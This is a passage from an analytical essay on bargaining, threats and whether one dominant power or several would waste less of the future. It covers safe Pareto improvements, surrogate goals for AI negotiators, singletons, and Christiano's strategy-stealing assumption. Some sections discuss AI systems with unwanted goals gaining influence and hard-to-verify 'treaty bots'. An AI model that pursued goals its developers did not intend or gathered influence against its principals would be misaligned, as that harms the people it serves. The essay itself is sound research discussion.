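If a law against threats were too strict, it could block useful trades or let a majority ban whatever it disliked. As an example, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics, though a minority values these drugs highly. Parties that expected to gain from threats might also refuse to agree to any such law, or break it once they were strong enough.

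Distant settlers would be hard to police, so a law would have to work mostly through what they took with them. If every settlement had AI systems that refused to create suffering as leverage, outside police might not be needed. But someone would have to make sure that every settler had such a system before leaving, and that nobody removed it later.

### Making executed threats harmless

A less ambitious idea is to let the parties bargain as hard as before but change what happens if they fail to agree. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it is a safe Pareto improvement if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The parties therefore don't have to agree on who would have won or what would be fair.

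Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to an expert delegate, who can either send the army to demand the desert or hold back. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

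Both governments now tell their delegates to leave the armies at home. Each delegate can still demand the desert or hold back, but must treat clashing demands as if they led to war. Since the delegates face the same choices with the same scores, they should choose as they would have before. But if both demand the desert, nobody fights, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

In the only equilibrium that treats both countries alike, each delegate makes a demand a quarter of the time, so both do with a one-in-sixteen chance. Each country can expect 0.75 without the new instructions and 1 with them.

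Each government must make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, because a country without an army would be helpless against a country with one. The delegates must also act as if a harmless clash were a disaster. Human diplomats might find that difficult, but an AI delegate might not if its developers could control its goals.

A target of extortion can apply the same idea by adopting a surrogate goal, something it did not previously care about but now protects as firmly as what really matters to it. For example, Bob could build an AI negotiator that objects to a harmless pattern of flashing lights as strongly as it objects to cruelty to animals. If Alice could get the same concessions by threatening to flash the lights, and flashing them was slightly easier for her than harming animals, she would have no reason to threaten the animals. If the negotiator refused her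 demands, she would only flash some lights. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

The surrogate goal has to be attractive enough to draw threats away from the original goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the target may not know how attractive each threat is to the threatener. If Bob overestimated what it would cost Alice to harm animals, he might choose a surrogate that was too expensive for her to target.

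### Getting both sides to take part

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether each party would choose such an arrangement for itself. They model parties that act through computer programs that can read one another's code. A renegotiation program first bargains as its owner would have anyway. If the result is wasteful and the other program can also renegotiate, each program lists outcomes that both parties would prefer, and they take one that appears on both lists. For instance, two countries on the brink of war could agree to a lottery of the kind Powell described.

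Under certain assumptions, it can be proved that parties will choose programs that guarantee each of them at least its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. When two sides divide 100 units, one efficient outcome gives the first side nothing, and another gives the second side nothing. Either side could therefore still lose everything, but neither can end up worse off than if it had surrendered completely. This guarantee is modest, but it would still be a great improvement when one side threatens mass torture.

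The proof depends on each party believing that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this belief needs more study. A party that expects a milder outcome if talks fail may demand more, much as insured drivers may take more risks. Its opponent will therefore want to verify that the agreement hasn't raised its demands. Reading the party's code could make this possible, but it could also make aggressive commitments easier to believe, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns.

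Later work relies on different kinds of commitment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check after the fact. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the parties pay each other or outsiders. In one example, two drivers each get −9 if they crash, while every other outcome gives them a total of 6. They agree to play a symbolic game instead and never actually crash. If the symbolic game ends in a crash, they pay an outsider 24 in total, which leaves them as badly off as if they had really crashed. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver has a one-in-six chance of refusing to swerve, that right is worth two-thirds of a unit, which the drivers can share whatever happens.

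Rivals who controlled everything within reach would have no outsider to sell these rights to, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that two separate groups of players could swap them, so that one group's bad luck would benefit the other. In tests on randomly generated two-player games, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder, since the players could argue over who should pay whom. Two parties might therefore agree that they should avoid a disaster but fail to agree on how.

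Extorters would still gain under all of these schemes. The schemes are designed to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, because otherwise the stronger side would refuse to take part. If Bob would have given Alice 30 to protect the animals, his new negotiator would give her 30 to stop her flashing the lights. Surrogate goals could therefore prevent most of the suffering in the earlier calculations, but people with scruples would be just as vulnerable to losing their resources.

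A negotiator probably has to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, because one that already knows it has nothing real to lose has no reason to moderate its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AI systems or their developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse.

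## Whether one dominant power would lose more value than several

A single dominant power would have no equal to fight, race or threaten, so it could avoid most of the waste described so far. But the whole future would then depend on what it wanted. Several powers would probably have a wider range of values, though they might destroy some of their resources.

### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom argues for a singleton because some problems may have no solution while several independent powers are at the top. These include arms races, races that burn up the resources of space, and extreme inequality. If countries formed a singleton before anyone had a decisive lead, it could share out the gains from a breakthrough instead of leaving them to the inventor. It could also change the rules of competition so that people or machines with traits nobody wanted did not gradually displace everyone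 else.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also raise the possibility that superintelligence leads to a weapon that could kill everyone and is cheap to build once invented. Suppose each independent power has a 1% chance per century of using such a weapon or losing control of it. The chance of this happening at least once in a thousand years is then about 63% with ten powers and about 10% with one.

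They want somebody to be able to form a singleton if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, but they do not favour one in all circumstances. This is hard to arrange safely, because whoever could take over in an emergency could also take over when there is no emergency. Creating a singleton might also cause the war it was meant to prevent, if one country tried to impose it on others that could fight back.

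### Staking everything on one set of values

If a country goes bad today, the rest of the world limits the damage. Bostrom points out that other countries can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. Millions of East Germans left for the West before 1961, and the comparison with West Germany helped bring the regime down in 1989. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable.

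Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that if only a few people hold power, none of them will have the right moral view. If one person in a hundred has it and rulers are a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one ruler has it is 1% with a single ruler, about 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

On a linear view, those extra chances are worth nothing unless the rulers trade. If each ruler has a 1% chance of using its share well, ten rulers will achieve 1% of the possible value on average, the same as a single ruler. But if any ruler with the right view could bargain for 90% of what it wanted, as the utilitarians did in the earlier example of dividing the galaxies, ten rulers would achieve about 8.6% on average, and a single ruler still only 1%. The case for several powers therefore depends heavily on how well they can trade.

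Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator, given good conditions, would probably work out what was truly valuable and pursue it. They doubt this because a dictator might not want advice that challenged his aims, just as politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Great wealth also does not seem to make people very generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and could earn $800 billion a year from it at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion a year.

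A very rich ruler, however, might need only a little generosity to provide for everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. The danger is a ruler who gives nothing. If each possible ruler has an even chance of caring slightly about other people, and any caring ruler could help people everywhere, the chance that everyone else is left with nothing is one in two under a single ruler and about one in a thousand under ten independent rulers.

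On some views even a kind singleton would do wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with their lives at will, even if that person never does, so the slave of a gentle master is still unfree. Total power might also change whoever held it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others of similar strength, who can object or refuse to help. A ruler who needed nobody would not feel that pressure. The position would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake.

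### A lottery or a tenth each

Suppose ten equally strong parties can either hold a lottery in which the winner gets everything or take a tenth each. The lottery represents one dominant power, which could have any party's values, and sharing represents several powers, where conflict may destroy some of the total.

If having all the resources is worth 1 to a party with linear values, then a guaranteed tenth of them and a one-in-ten chance of getting them all are each worth 0.1. Any waste from conflict between the powers sharing the resources makes the lottery the better option. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the guaranteed tenth is worth 0.32 and the lottery is still worth 0.10, so sharing is better unless conflict destroys more than 90% of the resources.

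Most values may lie between these. If n parties each value a share s of the resources at s^a, sharing is better unless conflict destroys more than 1 − n^(1 − 1/a) of the resources.

| How value grows with resources | Two parties | Ten parties | A hundred parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (a = 1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slightly less than in proportion (a = 0.9) | 7% | 23% | 40% |
| Considerably less (a = 0.75) | 21% | 54% | 78% |
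| As the square root (a = 0.5) | 50% | 90% | 99% |

If each additional unit of resources is worth even slightly less than the last, ten parties will be willing to accept a lot of waste. Bostrom and colleagues think that ordinary people feel this way about power as well as wealth. Most would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own.

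Even if a party values resources linearly, sharing can be better for it if total power corrupts. Suppose the party has a 90% chance of keeping its values as one of ten equal powers, but only a 70% chance if it wins everything. A one-in-ten chance of winning everything is then worth 0.07 to it, and a certain tenth is worth 0.09, so sharing is better unless conflict destroys more than about 22% of the resources.

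The lottery looks better to anyone who mainly wants the world to be free of a particular horror. If one of the ten parties would use its resources for cruelty, sharing makes some cruelty certain, while the lottery has a 90% chance of avoiding it entirely. On a linear view the two options are also equal here, since each gives a tenth of resources to cruelty on average.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the future as all or nothing, because if different groups each get part of the resources, the future could be partly good by many people's standards. Like the lottery comparison, this argument works only if the groups can keep what they get.

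### Whether each party would keep its share

The best-known reason to expect shares to last comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total of 1. Taylor's games are also symmetric, so a player's share depends on everyone's actions, not on who the player is. The shares may also depend on something nobody knows in advance, such as which technology will matter.

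Suppose a coalition has 90 of the 100 players and knows how the other ten choose their actions. It can split into nine groups of ten and have each group choose in the same way. If the outsiders choose at random, each group uses the same probabilities but makes its own draw. By symmetry, all ten groups can expect the same share, so the coalition gets nine-tenths of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. In general, if a coalition knows how the others choose and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

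A party with only a tenth has no such guarantee. Taylor proves this with a game like one in which each player names a number from 1 to 1,000 and those who name the most popular number split everything. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 49 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming it too, so the 51 get nearly everything. Six of the ten powers might similarly leave the other four with almost nothing. Large majorities are safer, though a reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two-thirds cannot get more than half.

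In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied this reasoning to a world where AI systems with goals nobody wanted control 1% of resources and humans control the rest. If the assumption holds, a human group of similar size can match any strategy such an AI might use and gain about as much flexible influence, which it can use later for whatever it decides it wants. For example, if the AI makes money by building robots, people can have their own AI do the same and keep the money. Humans should then end up with about 99% of the influence.

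Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, which fall into four groups.

| Why copying might fail | Christiano's cases |
|---|---|
| Some goals are easier to build in, spread or agree on | Developers can't give AI the goals they want; institutions pursue aims of their own; simple ideologies persuade more people; parties with simple goals coordinate better; values change between generations |
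| Humans have needs and wants that an AI may lack | Humans need to stay alive; they want contact with others who might manipulate them; they care about more than long-run influence |
| Some parties will risk or threaten the total | A minority threatens destruction; a reckless party takes risks that others refuse |
| The situation may be stranger than it looks | Many civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations |

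The first case worries Christiano most. If every powerful AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, only someone who wanted paperclips would gain by building one. He is perhaps a tenth as worried about ordinary changes in values between generations, since today's values also came from such changes. Other cases lead to a smaller loss. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1% on gaining influence, while humans spend a tenth of their 99% on influence and the rest on living well. The AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano thinks a majority might win some of that back, for example by taxing those who save.

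He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He adds that a majority does not always have to copy a minority, because it can often stop the minority instead. Twenty-three of his readers estimated the probability that the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on, and their median answer was only 28%, with a range of 5% to 75%.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, asked in the comments what would happen if people failed to realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano replied that if they expected others to be gathering more useful resources, their AI could do what the others were doing. Dai answered that knowing a rival is ahead may not be enough to copy it. Someone playing chess against a far stronger AI can see that it is gaining better positions but can't do the same without handing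 every move to an AI of their own. That would be safe only if they could trust their AI with that much control. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on whether AI does what its owners want.

### When the total is not fixed

Dai also objects that the real world is far from a unit-sum game, because wars and technological races can destroy what the parties are competing for. In Dai's example, A and B compete and at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0. Both value a disaster, in which neither wins, at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait, or gamble, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If A waits, B has the same options. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

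B would gamble if it got the chance, because gambling is worth 1.8 to it and waiting only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from taking the same gamble and 2 from surrendering. It surrenders because it would rather lose to B than run a 40% risk of disaster. This avoids disaster, but B gets everything.

Defenders of the assumption reply that if people could reliably make AI do what they wanted, the total would be almost fixed for anyone who cared mainly about the very long run, apart from unusual dangers such as vacuum decay. They also doubt that a race for the galaxies would use up many resources, though Dai answers that racers could still send more probes.

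The physics of long flights mostly supports the defenders on how much a race for distant resources would waste. They are less convincing about the years before anyone leaves the solar system, when one war or one badly built AI might ruin everything. A single way to cause disaster could also change each party's share, as in Dai's example, because a reckless party can profit from the danger even if no disaster happens.

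A careful party should therefore not count on keeping its full tenth. If it expects bolder rivals to take half of that share, the remaining 5% is worth about 0.22 to it with square-root values, so it would still prefer sharing to the lottery. But with linear values, the 5% is worth 0.05 and the lottery 0.1, so it would prefer the lottery. A party that values every galaxy equally and refuses to take reckless risks has the most to lose from a world of several powers.

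### Futures nobody chose

Parties could also keep their shares but lose their values. Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced, but nobody at the time could have organised the whole world to refuse farming.

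Something similar could happen to digital minds that compete for work. Those that worked harder or feared failure more might make more copies of themselves, and after many generations their goals might be very different from those of the people who built the first ones. Bostrom has suggested that they could even stop being conscious, if consciousness did not help them compete. In the lottery comparison, all ten parties might then keep their tenths but use them for purposes that none would have accepted at the start.

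Competition seems weaker than this today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and restricting it probably slows their growth. Assadi thinks the present may be unusual. Most people live far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that make them less competitive. Technology also changes too fast for any one set of habits to displace all the others. If growth and invention eventually stopped, the most competitive habits could have enough time to do so.

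He describes three things that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help in competition but that nobody wants. Independent powers could agree to ban them. Or defence could become so strong that a group could live as it liked without its rivals taking over. Distance once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in this way, because farmers did not have ships that could reach them. Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future would be inevitable without any of these, so its probability is at least

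P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement) × P(no strong defence),

where each later probability supposes that the earlier protections have failed. If all three are 50%, the result is 12.5%. To get it down to 1%, someone would have to be about 78% confident in each protection, given that the earlier ones had failed. These figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI.

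The earlier calculations on war between galaxies suggest that defence could eventually provide this protection. But rivals in one solar system can hardly dodge or hide, so competition could change their values before they were far enough apart to ignore one another.

A world government would help much only if it lasted. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, because people have organised into larger and larger units, from bands to states to international bodies. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a state that did so for a million years would last for only about a thousandth of the time left if the Earth stays habitable for another billion. Hanson has suggested that a government with no competitors might also decay, and people who expect competition to shape history should doubt how well anyone could plan against it.

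### Arrangements in between

According to Bostrom, a singleton could contain many independent groups with different aims. A federation strong enough to stop its members from attacking each other might therefore count as a singleton, even if the members decided everything else for themselves.

The early United States shows how hard it is to give a federation the right amount of power. Assadi is unsure whether the country was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money, which they often failed to send. The Constitution created a stronger government, but eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed.

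People can sometimes share resources without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best fishing. They also enforced the rules themselves, which was fairly easy because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice a cheat already there. Powers that divided the solar system would find it harder to notice cheats, and one successful cheat might be enough to end the agreement.

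The ten powers could sign a treaty that gave each a tenth of all resources and required everyone to resist an attacker. A lone attacker would face nine times its own strength. The treaty would be much weaker against a group of six, which would outnumber the rest by three to two. The six might be reluctant to attack if they expected four of their own members to turn on the other two afterwards, but they might trust one another enough not to expect this.

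Machines might enforce such a treaty more reliably than its members would. Assadi mentions "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together and that would carry out an agreement autonomously. The rivals would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the design, which could be difficult. In a 2015 programming contest run with a group that works to reduce nuclear danger, contestants had to write warhead-inspection software with a hidden way to cheat. The winning program could approve a fake warhead containing very little nuclear material, so a country could have claimed to dismantle weapons that it had kept.

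Anyone who captured a joint guard strong enough to defeat any member could use it to seize everything. Suppose the guard uses 5% of all resources, and there is a 10% chance that one of the ten parties, each equally likely, captures it and takes everything that is left. If each party values resources by their square root, this arrangement is worth about 0.29 to each, far more than the lottery's 0.10. It also beats sharing without a guard if conflict would otherwise destroy more than about 18% of all resources. A party that values resources linearly would expect 0.095, slightly less than from the lottery, unless peace raised the value of its share by making trade easier.

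The members would also have to decide what else to forbid. A rule against attack would still let a cruel member do as it liked within its own territory. Letting a majority ban whatever it disliked would be as risky for minorities here as in a law against threats. A short list of forbidden acts, with a large majority needed to add to it, would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder to stop kinds of cruelty that nobody had foreseen.

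Lotteries could still be useful. Christiano suggests that people could set resources aside for a future lottery, take time to become wiser, and agree before the draw on how the winner should use them. They could also keep the right to veto some uses. A guaranteed minimum would help too. If each of the ten parties kept 1% and the winner took the other 90%, the lottery would be worth about 0.19 to a party with square-root values, nearly twice as much as without the minimum. Its value to a linear party would not change.

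Each party could choose for itself whether to join a lottery. If five of the ten had linear values, they could pool their tenths and draw lots for the combined half, while the other five kept their shares. The linear parties might gain, since four fewer powers would be left to quarrel. But the winner would need only one ally for a majority, so the five cautious parties would have good reason to demand firm guarantees before the draw.
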